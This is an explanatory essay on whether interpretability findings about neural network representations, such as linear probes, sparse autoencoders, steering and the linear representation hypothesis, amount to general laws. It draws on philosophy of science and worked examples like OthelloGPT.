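# Whether Interpretability Findings Yield General Laws of Learned Representations

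## Representations, features and the tools that look for them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and translation software. Engineers design how a network learns, but nobody writes the rules it ends up following. Those rules are spread across millions or billions of numbers. Interpretability researchers search these numbers, and the numbers the network computes from them, for something a person can understand, such as a place where the network represents whether a noun is plural, or a few parts that together do addition.

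The field has collected many such findings, most of them about one network each, and it is unclear how far they generalize. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask what "new laws of nature governing the mechanisms of minds" the study of AI systems might reveal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, rate one of the field's main hypotheses as a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

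### Layers, activations and concepts

A neural network takes its input as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which start at random values determined by a number called the seed. Two training runs that differ only in seed end with different weights, even though they use the same data and design.

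An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of graph paper, and a list of 768 marks a point in a 768-dimensional space, where distances and angles work as they do on paper. This space is called the layer's activation space. Each entry in the list corresponds to one neuron, and each neuron has its own axis in the space. A direction is an arrow (a vector) in the space, and it can point along an axis or anywhere in between.

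Most large language models are transformers, a design that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps an activation for every token at every layer. A transformer layer adds to the activation and does not replace it. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Barez and colleagues use,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a token's activation after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is what the attention part of the layer brings in from other tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on each token separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Whatever layer 8 adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it.

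A concept is a property that a human can name, such as "is a month" or "is true". Saying that a network represents a concept means at least that its activations differ in some regular way between inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it. This is a very weak requirement. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that no layer can add information about the input, so the pixels of a photograph already contain everything the last layer could reveal about it. The layers change how easy that information is to extract. To illustrate this, the paper shows a picture of a lion beside the same file as raw hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person can recognize the danger only from the picture.

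Researchers therefore usually use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not humans have a word for it. The presence of information in the activations is not enough. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects what the model does with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) instead defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down further. Sharkey and colleagues concede that there is no satisfying formal definition yet. "Representation" also has two meanings. It can refer to the way activations carry information about the input or to the space in which the activations lie.

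### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a concept. The researcher collects inputs and labels each one by hand or by rule (for example, "month" or "not a month"). The researcher then runs the network on the inputs, saves the activations at one layer, and trains the probe on those activations and their labels. The network's weights don't change. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the name, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

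Take an invented network whose activations have only two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$. A linear probe computes a score, $w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + b$, and turns it into a probability with the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. Training starts from arbitrary values, say all zeros, where every word gets a probability of 0.5. It then shifts $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ little by little so that the probability rises for the words with the label "month" and falls for the rest. For a linear probe this search has no false summits, so it does not get stuck on a second-best answer. Suppose it stops at $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$:

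| Word | Activation | Score | Probability of "month" |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| May | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| chair | (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| river | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| October (not in the training data) | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |

The probe gives the researcher an accuracy on words left out of its training, here one correct answer for October, and a direction, (2, −1), along which "month-ness" increases. Moving by (2, −1) raises the score by 5, while moving at right angles to it, such as by (1, 2), leaves the score unchanged. For a concept with many values, such as which of the twelve months a word names, the probe has one such direction per value, and Alain and Bengio's formula becomes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

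A probe's high accuracy means little without a baseline. Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A researcher who saw only the 98% accuracy might have concluded that the network had learned something. A probe can also memorise its own training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control for this by Hewitt and Liang, who trained the same probe again on randomly shuffled labels and subtracted that accuracy from the real one. The gap tended to be large for linear probes but often not for more flexible ones, which is one reason linear probes became the standard.

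### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which can only find what someone thought to label, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Training builds the dictionary from a large number of activations, usually with many more entries than an activation has dimensions.

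In the form that Bereska and Gavves give, the encoder first turns the activation $h$ into a code $z$, with one number for each latent:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b)$$

ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction $d_i$ by its number in the code and adds up the results, $\hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i$. Training looks for the weights that make the following loss as small as possible on average:

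$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rewritten one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of the code. The researcher sets $\lambda$, which determines how much the penalty counts relative to the error. Researchers also usually fix every dictionary direction at length 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by pairing very small codes with very long directions.

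To see what the penalty does, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can write the activation exactly as 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, for a total code of 7, or as 5 of the third, for a total code of 5. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so the single latent gives the lower loss. The loss is lowest with 4.95 of the third direction, because the small error this leaves adds less to the loss than the last 0.05 of code would. The penalty thus favors one description over another that fits the activation equally well. This preference rests on the assumption that the network's own features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input.

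An SAE's latents come without labels. To label one, a person or a language model looks at the texts on which it is most active and guesses what they share. A latent that responds to "January", "May" and "October" gets the label "month", but this doesn't establish that the latent matches a feature of the network. The guesses can also be badly wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which annotators gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

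### Changing activations

Probes and SAEs only observe. To find out what an activation does, researchers change it in mid-computation and let the remaining layers run.

Steering means adding a direction to the activation, usually multiplied by some chosen strength. In the two-dimensional example, adding (2, −1) to the activation for "chair" moves it from (1, 3) to (3, 2), where "October" lies, and raises the probe's score from −2 to 3. Those changes follow from arithmetic, but the effect on the model's output has to be tested, for instance by checking whether the model now continues the sentence as though it contained a month.

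Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity by setting a neuron to zero, replacing its value with its average, or deleting the part of an activation that lies along a given direction. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "the capital of France is". The experimenter records the activations for the same prompt about Italy, copies one of them into the run about France, and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Researchers repeat this for many components to try to isolate a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out one computation.

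These experiments can also miss parts of a mechanism. Bereska and Gavves note that if either of two components can do a job alone, removing one of them changes nothing, although patching either one in would restore the behaviour. Some networks also compensate when a component is removed, which makes an important component look unimportant. Successfully steering a model with a direction does not show that the behaviour depends on that direction alone. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction that controls whether a language model refuses a request, and point out that the model may also encode refusal in other places and other forms that nobody has found yet.

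### Reading a concept and using it

A probe can find a concept that the network does not use. This happens often enough that a claim that the network uses a concept needs separate evidence, from interventions. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case where the correct value was in a language model's activations but the model did not output it. On trials where the model had just given the wrong answer, a linear probe on its final layer picked out the right one 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

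The additive residual stream helps explain how this can happen, since information stays in the sum whether or not later layers use it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines one example, a language model's estimate of how expert its conversation partner is. Probes detected the estimate most easily at layer 8, but changing it there did not affect the output. Changes began to have an effect only near layer 36. The experiment covers one model and 28 base conversations, all written by that model, so the layer numbers may not be typical.

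Activations can also affect a network's output when probes decode them poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a twelve-layer vision network that counts black shapes in an image. The network splits the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They copied the middle-layer activation of a square from an image with two objects into the same position in an image that contained only that square. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count from such tokens only poorly. In the final layers, probes on the object tokens exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying the activation had no effect. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, all in one trained network. With three or four objects, copying moved the answer toward the true count but sometimes not all the way.

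Probes can still provide some evidence of what a model uses. Belinkov reports two experiments on language models with opposite results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed the directions that probes for parts of speech and syntax relied on, and found that high probe accuracy did not reliably go with a large loss of performance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) suggests how both results can be true. It splits activations into SAE latents and ranks them twice, by how heavily a probe weights them and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer depends on them. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer far more often than ablating the same number that ranked high only on the probe's list. A probe's direction can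 therefore mix parts that the network uses with parts that only correlate with the concept.

### Three hypotheses

Much of the work with these tools rests on three general claims, all of them still open to test.

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that networks encode features as directions in activation space. The claim applies to some features in its weak form and to all of them in its strong form. If the strong form is false, linear probes and SAEs will miss or distort some of the features a network encodes, because they look only for directions.

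Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than their activation spaces have dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Storing features along these nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, meaning that each feature shows up faintly in the readings for others. SAE dictionaries are much longer than the activations they describe to allow for the extra features.

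Universality is the claim that different networks learn the same features or circuits. The networks may differ only in their random seed, or also in their training data, size or architecture.

Suppose a probe finds "month of the year" in one model. Its accuracy holds up on new words and against a control with shuffled labels, and steering along its direction changes what the model writes about dates. The researcher has certainly found something, but what can they now expect of another concept, such as "day of the week" or "is true", or of another model, even one that differs only in its random seed?

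## What would make a finding about representations a law

The month probe's result justifies expectations about another concept or another network only if it is an instance of a law rather than a fact about this one case. Philosophers of science have long struggled to draw this distinction, because a sentence can be true everywhere and always without being a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares the sentence that all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter with the same sentence about uranium spheres. Both are true as far as anyone knows. But only cost prevents someone from making a larger gold sphere, whereas that much uranium would far exceed the critical mass at which a chain reaction starts. Only the uranium sentence therefore supports a claim about what would happen if someone tried to make a larger sphere.

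### Laws and accidents

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman called a statement lawlike if its instances confirm it, meaning that they give some reason to believe it of unexamined cases. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to expect that other pieces do too, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think the other men are. The predicates in lawlike statements are called projectible.

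Goodman also showed how hard it is to give a rule for which predicates we can project from old cases to new ones. His invented predicate "grue" applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two generalizations disagree about any emerald first examined after that date. Goodman's solution was to favor "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have a long record of projecting it, and they have no such record with "grue".

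Few predicates in interpretability have been used in many past generalizations. The cases examined so far also share a trait that could matter: researchers can train a probe only on a concept that they can name and label. Suppose linear probes succeed on 200 such concepts. This supports "concepts that people can label are linearly decodable" at least as well as it supports "all features are directions", but only the second claim covers features that have no human name. The 200 successes may be evidence of a law about all features, or the pattern may hold only for concepts that people can label. Testing more labelled concepts won't settle which.

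### Laws that have exceptions

Reutlinger, Schurz and colleagues (2024) note in an encyclopedia entry on ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") laws that philosophers traditionally focused on physics and took laws to be, at minimum, true universal statements that support counterfactual claims. Biology and psychology have few such statements. If a law had to hold without exception, interpretability, like most sciences, would probably have none.

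Jerry Fodor explained in *Special Sciences* (1974) how there can be laws outside physics, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. Money can be metal, paper or strings of shells, and no physical description picks out all of it and nothing else. The law concerns money as such, so it can hold across all these materials. It has exceptions for the same reason: the physical events behind a transaction sometimes take an unusual course, and the usual economic result does not follow. A law about features could work in the same way. For example, a regularity in how networks represent months might hold across seeds even though the weights differ. This requires "feature" to pick out a real kind, as "money" does in economics, and whether it does is part of the dispute.

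Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that even physics relies on unstated conditions. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two bodies as $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$. If the bodies are also electrically charged, the total force between them differs from this. Adding "if no other force is at work" makes the formula true of the total force, but then it applies to hardly any real bodies. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she traced most regular behaviour to special arrangements, such as the solar system, that have stable parts and some protection from interference. A standard recipe for training language models looks like another such arrangement, and some regularities in the resulting networks may hold only for networks trained that way.

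The condition "other things being equal" can make a claim empty. "Features are directions, other things being equal" can never turn out false if every concept that a linear probe misses counts as a case where other things were not equal.

John Beatty is more sceptical about laws outside physics and chemistry in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995). Beatty holds that some generalisations in biology are mathematics, physics or chemistry applied to living things, and that the others describe outcomes of evolution, which could have been different and can still change. One example of the second kind is Mendel's rule that each of a parent's two copies of a gene ends up in half of its sex cells. Some genes in mice and fruit flies end up in far more than half, and the machinery that keeps the split even for other genes is itself a product of evolution.

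Some results about representations follow from mathematics alone, while others depend on how networks are built and trained. Superposition relies on the geometric fact that a high-dimensional space has room for more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. If networks do store features along those directions, that is a result of today's architectures, data and training methods, and it might not hold if those change.

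Sandra Mitchell thought biological generalisations could be laws even though they are contingent. In *Dimensions of Scientific Law* (2000), she treated lawfulness as a matter of degree. A relation is more stable if it holds under a wider range of conditions, and stronger if one side more narrowly determines the other, from a slight change in probability up to a single possible outcome. Energy conservation is extremely stable, Mendel's rule is less so, and a truth about the coins in someone's pocket is barely stable at all. A relation can be stable without being strong. For example, smoking raises the risk of lung cancer in every population that epidemiologists have studied, but most smokers never get the disease.

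James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that a generalisation explains something only if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on its own variables. Barometer readings fall before storms, but pushing the needle down does not bring on a storm, so this generalisation does not explain storms. An explanatory generalisation does not have to hold under every intervention or apply everywhere. When a proper intervention changes one variable, any effect it has on the other must come through the first. This restricts steering experiments, because a very large added vector can disrupt the whole computation, and the change in output then reveals little about the concept.

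### Explanation without laws

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed instead that much of biology explains things without laws. To explain how one nerve cell signals to another, a neuroscientist describes how the first cell releases a chemical, how the molecules cross a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, and how channels in that cell then open. The explanation lies in these parts, what they do and how they fit together, and adding a law would not improve it.

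Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the ultimate aim of interpretability is to find explanations of this kind. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give an example in *Mechanistic?*. A language model that reads "ABABA" can predict "B" because some of its attention heads (units that bring in information from other tokens) locate an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. Finding these heads in a network explains part of its behaviour, even if no other network has them.

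The mechanistic view gives a good reason to value findings about single models, but it still involves regularities. Machamer, Darden and Craver themselves expect a mechanism to work in the same way, for the most part, under the same conditions. Saphra and Wiegreffe define a causal mechanism as a function governed by "lawlike regularities", a phrase they borrow from earlier work on causation. A researcher who expects to find the same heads in another network needs a generalisation about networks, which a description of one mechanism cannot provide.

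### Five tests

Hooker (1998), in *Laws, natural*, finds that the wide variety of putative laws in current science poses problems for every existing account of laws. Together, though, the accounts above yield five tests that a finding can pass or fail separately.

Hooke's law, for example, relates the force $F$ that a spring exerts to the distance $x$ it has stretched, as $F = kx$, where $k$ is the spring's stiffness. If a steel spring stretches by 2 cm under a pull of 1 newton, then $k$ is 50 newtons per metre, and the force at 3.5 cm should be 1.75 newtons.

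| Test | Account behind it | Hooke's law | Question for a finding about representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fodor and Beatty; Mitchell's stability | Covers metal springs of all shapes, and many other solids under small loads | Which concepts, layers and networks does it cover? |
| Precision | Mitchell's strength | Gives one force for each distance, once someone has measured $k$ | Does it give a number or a shape that a measurement could contradict? |
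| Invariance under intervention | Woodward | Still holds when an experimenter stretches the spring on purpose | Does it still hold when researchers change the activations or the training? |
| Prediction of unexamined cases | Goodman | Two or three measurements predict the rest of the range | Is it right about texts, concepts or networks that played no part in finding it? |
| Stated limits | Cartwright | Fails beyond the elastic limit, where the spring no longer returns to its old length | Does it specify in advance where it will fail? |

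Hooke's law does well on all five, although it fails for any spring stretched far enough. Its form is the same for every spring, but the constant $k$ varies from spring to spring. A regularity about networks could be similar. Perhaps all networks encode "month" along a direction, but the direction differs from network to network. A probe trained on one network would then be useless on another, even though the general claim about directions would still be true.

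Physicists also know why Hooke's law holds for so many materials and fails under large loads. Near the resting shape of almost any solid, the stored energy grows roughly with the square of the displacement, $E \approx \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, so the force, which is the slope of that curve, is roughly $kx$. At larger displacements, other terms in the energy become important.

A finding about representations that passed all five tests across many architectures and training sets would deserve to be called a law as much as Hooke's law does. If it passed them only for transformers trained on English text, for example, it would be a conditional generalisation, which would still be valuable to people who work with such models. A finding that a steering direction works in one model, without evidence from others, is a fact about that model. Wide scope cannot make up for failure on the other tests. For example,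 the claim that the activations of every trained network carry some information about its input is probably true of all useful networks, but it predicts almost nothing.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability claims often fail to generalise because the evidence and the claim address different questions. They sort these questions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung "ladder". In one of their examples, a linear probe predicts from layer 12 whether a text is positive or negative, with 92% accuracy on new texts. This is evidence of association, the lowest rung, because it shows that the activations and the sentiment go together. The middle rung, intervention, concerns how the output changes, on average, when an experimenter changes the activations. The top rung concerns counterfactuals about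 one particular run, such as whether a model that judged a review positive would have judged it negative if a certain activation had been different.

The estimand is the quantity that would answer the researcher's question. For a sentiment probe, it is how well a linear classifier can recover sentiment from layer 12. For a steering experiment, it might be the average change in the output. Usually several hypotheses about the network fit the available evidence equally well, and these form an equivalence class. The evidence identifies the estimand if all of these hypotheses give it the same value, even though the evidence cannot single out one hypothesis. Otherwise, the question remains open. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

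A small invented example shows how this affects a sentiment direction. Suppose layer 12 holds two numbers for each text, $(s, t)$. The first is 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. The second is 1 for texts about films and −1 for texts about restaurants. The later layers compute the model's verdict on sentiment from $s$ alone. The researcher doesn't know any of this, and happens to have collected only positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews. Here are the scores that three different probes would give:

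| Probe direction | Positive film review (1, 1) | Negative restaurant review (−1, −1) | Negative film review (−1, 1) | Effect of adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 | Verdict more positive |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | Verdict unchanged |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 | Verdict more positive |

All three probes correctly classify every text the researcher has, and another million reviews of the same two sorts would not distinguish between the probes. Their accuracy shows that sentiment is linearly decodable from this layer, but not which direction the network uses. Even a balanced collection that included negative film reviews would show only that $s$ tracks sentiment. The association would be the same if the later layers used $t$, or neither number, so it does not justify a claim about the effects of an intervention.

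Steering rules out (0, 1), because adding it doesn't change the verdict. It doesn't rule out (1, 1), because adding that makes the verdict more positive, though it also shifts the topic towards films. A researcher who measures only the verdict could easily report (1, 1) as "the sentiment direction". To rule out (1, 1), the researcher has to try texts in which topic and sentiment vary independently, or check whether steering also changes what the model writes about.

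Counterfactual claims need more than evidence from interventions. Suppose steering a model turns its verdict from positive to negative on 60 of 100 reviews. That average does not determine what steering would have done to review number 101. Pearl's method for such questions is to infer the background factors from the observed run, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching carries out only the second step, without a model of what has to stay fixed.

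This last argument is weaker for networks than for most things scientists study. A doctor cannot give a patient a drug and also withhold it on the same day, but a researcher can run review 101 again with one activation changed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) emphasise in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks are deterministic functions, that experiments on them are perfectly reproducible, and that researchers can intervene at any point. Anyone with access to the model can therefore compute what would have happened if an activation had been different.

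A counterfactual about a concept is harder to specify. "If the review had been negative but otherwise the same" has to correspond to some change in the activations, and the researcher must already have chosen between (1, 0) and (1, 1) to know which change. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers overstate their evidence. They used language models as annotators to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The share was 47% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These figures depend heavily on their decision to put "encodes" and "represents" on the top rung, because many researchers use "encodes" to mean only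 that a probe can decode something. The annotators also agreed only moderately about which rung a claim belonged on. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy, and it is better evidence about researchers' vocabulary than about overclaiming.

How precisely the evidence must identify a representation depends on how the representation will be used. According to Joshi and colleagues, classification can tolerate any reversible linear mixing of the coordinates, because a linear probe can undo it. Steering may need only the right subspace for a concept, while editing knowledge requires the individual coordinates.

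A theorem can sometimes provide the missing uniqueness. Joshi and others proved one for sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Given enough variety in the pairs, the method recovers the concepts that change, up to their order and scale. It cannot separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together. The theorem's limits are stated in advance, as Cartwright's test requires, but it does not establish whether the network uses the recovered coordinates.

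Identifying a representation in one network does not show how another network represents the same thing. Suppose a series of interventions establishes that one model uses (1, 0) for sentiment. That claim passes the test of invariance but covers only one model. The theory of transportability in causal inference specifies when an effect found in one setting will hold in another, but Joshi and colleagues observe that interpretability research has largely not adopted it.

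### Realist and instrumentalist readings of "feature"

Researchers can interpret even a well-identified sentiment direction differently. On a realist reading, the network contains the feature whether or not anyone looks for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, unseen entities that researchers have to posit and then discover. On an instrumentalist reading, "sentiment feature" is a device for organising observations, and it is a good one if it helps people predict and control the model, whether or not it corresponds to anything in the network. Joshi and colleagues think much interpretability research implicitly makes the realist claim but demonstrates only usefulness.

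Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, reasons that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge on them, whereas if networks construct their representations, the main task is to understand the biases that the construction introduces. The case for convergence rests on the training data. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, these data inherit structure from the world, and a network generalises to the extent that it captures this structure. Two networks that generalise well should then have captured much of the same structure.

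An instrumentalist can accept that networks sometimes agree, but has no reason to expect it in general. They would naturally attribute agreement to a shared architecture, training set or objective, or to researchers examining both networks with the same tool, so they would expect it to weaken as these vary. If two runs of the same model with different seeds yield the same features, both instrumentalists and realists can explain it. Agreement between models with different designs and data, found with different tools, would favour realism.

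Disagreement between networks would not refute every form of realism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim is about the features of a given network, and they allow that networks sometimes memorise answers or use "bags of faulty heuristics". A faulty heuristic could be a real part of one network and have no counterpart in others. Convergence is therefore a test of whether networks find patterns that exist in the world, but a poor test of whether a feature exists in a particular model.

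Researchers who claim that networks converge also need to specify what converges. Williams and colleagues distinguish the content of a representation, such as positive sentiment, from its vehicle, the neuron or direction that carries it. Two networks can share the content and use different vehicles, much as two springs can obey the same law with different values of $k$. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct division into features. Biologists can study an animal as a system of organs or of cells, and neither is the only correct description. If the same is true of networks, two tools can divide the same activations differently without contradicting each other. But realists who predict agreement could then attribute almost any disagreement to a difference in level. To keep the prediction testable, researchers have to choose the level of description before they compare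 the networks.

Joshi and colleagues take a position between the two readings. They treat as real whatever stays the same across all the descriptions the evidence allows, without claiming to know what the hidden entities are. For instance, the distance between two points is the same in Cartesian and polar coordinates, although each point's coordinates differ. For networks, this suggests looking for relations that recur, such as which texts lie close together, even where no single direction or latent in one network matches one in another.

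## Linear directions: probing and intervention in single models

The linear representation hypothesis (LRH), which holds that networks represent features as directions, is the best-known general claim about learned representations and the leading candidate for a law. If it holds, a researcher who has studied "month" in one network can expect "is true" to be a direction in another. Most of the evidence comes from studying one model at a time.

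### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea is older than today's language models. Around 2013, researchers trained networks that gave each word one fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. They noticed that the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". To use invented numbers, if "man" is (2, 1) and "woman" is (2, 4), the step is (0, 3). Adding that step to "king" at (5, 1) gives (5, 4), which should be close to "queen".

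This suggests a test with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, scored 75% on one such test and under 30% on a larger one. Analogies worked for only some relations, and it was unclear why.

A 2022 paper by Elhage and others popularized the modern wording of the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. In 2024 Smith distinguished the strong form, that all features are linear, from the weak form, that some are. A single non-linear feature is enough to refute the strong form.

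Park and others proposed a causal version of the linear representation hypothesis. They started from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and made three claims: the differences between the paired words share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. They proved that a suitable way of measuring angles unifies the three, though only for a model's last layer. In the language model LLaMA 2 7B they found such directions for gender, plurals and country–capital pairs, but not for the relation between a part and its whole.

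### Black and white, mine and yours

A small transformer called OthelloGPT at first looked like a counterexample. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. OthelloGPT was trained only on lists of legal moves, such as "A4", without the rules or a picture of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) nevertheless recovered the colours on the board from the model's activations using non-linear probes, while linear probes did poorly.

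In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained network with different labels. Their probes classified each square as holding a disc of the player about to move ("mine"), holding a disc of the opponent ("yours"), or being empty.

| Method | Labels | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | | 34–37% |
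| Guessing the likeliest colour for each square and move number | black, white, empty | 62% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 62–75% |
| Non-linear probe | black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

Both sets of labels describe the same boards, but only one suits a linear probe. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ have the same sign. A linear probe that reads both numbers computes a score $am + bt + c$. The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to $2c$, and so do the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No choice of weights can therefore make both black scores positive and both white scores negative, so a network that encodes ownership and turn along two directions will look non-linear when probed for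 colour. Empty squares probably account for much of the 75% that the colour probe reached, since they are empty whoever's turn it is.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses these directions. To switch the owner of a disc, they added the "mine" or "yours" direction for its square to the activations at every layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. The older method, which adjusts activations step by step using a non-linear probe, averaged 0.12 errors.

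"Mine" is a strange predicate by Goodman's standards. In terms of colour, it means "black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones", which has the same form as "grue". Goodman would have favoured "black" because it has a longer record in descriptions of the game, but that choice leads to the wrong conclusion about the network. How entrenched a predicate is in human language is a poor guide to whether it projects from one activation to the next.

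But if researchers may redefine a concept until a linear probe succeeds, no result can count against the LRH. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. It could be described as representing distance non-linearly or squared distance linearly. In the Othello case, the new labels have independent support. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, a pattern the probes were not trained to find. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and success even with a one-layer version of the network.

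The network also seems to combine several methods of predicting legal moves, not all of which use its representation of the board. From about the middle of a game, its predictions are often correct at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules suffice once few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changes the predictions at that stage of the game, so the network seems to keep using it.

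### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a probe's accuracy on real and random labels to check whether the probe had merely memorised its training examples. They used ELMo, an early language model, and the task of labelling each word with its part of speech, from a set of 45.

For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in all sentences. "Ran" might always be number 12 and "dog" always number 31. No rule of grammar connects these labels, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its number. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

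| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large non-linear probe label real parts of speech almost equally well. But the non-linear probe could have scored almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

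Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem. Its method scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

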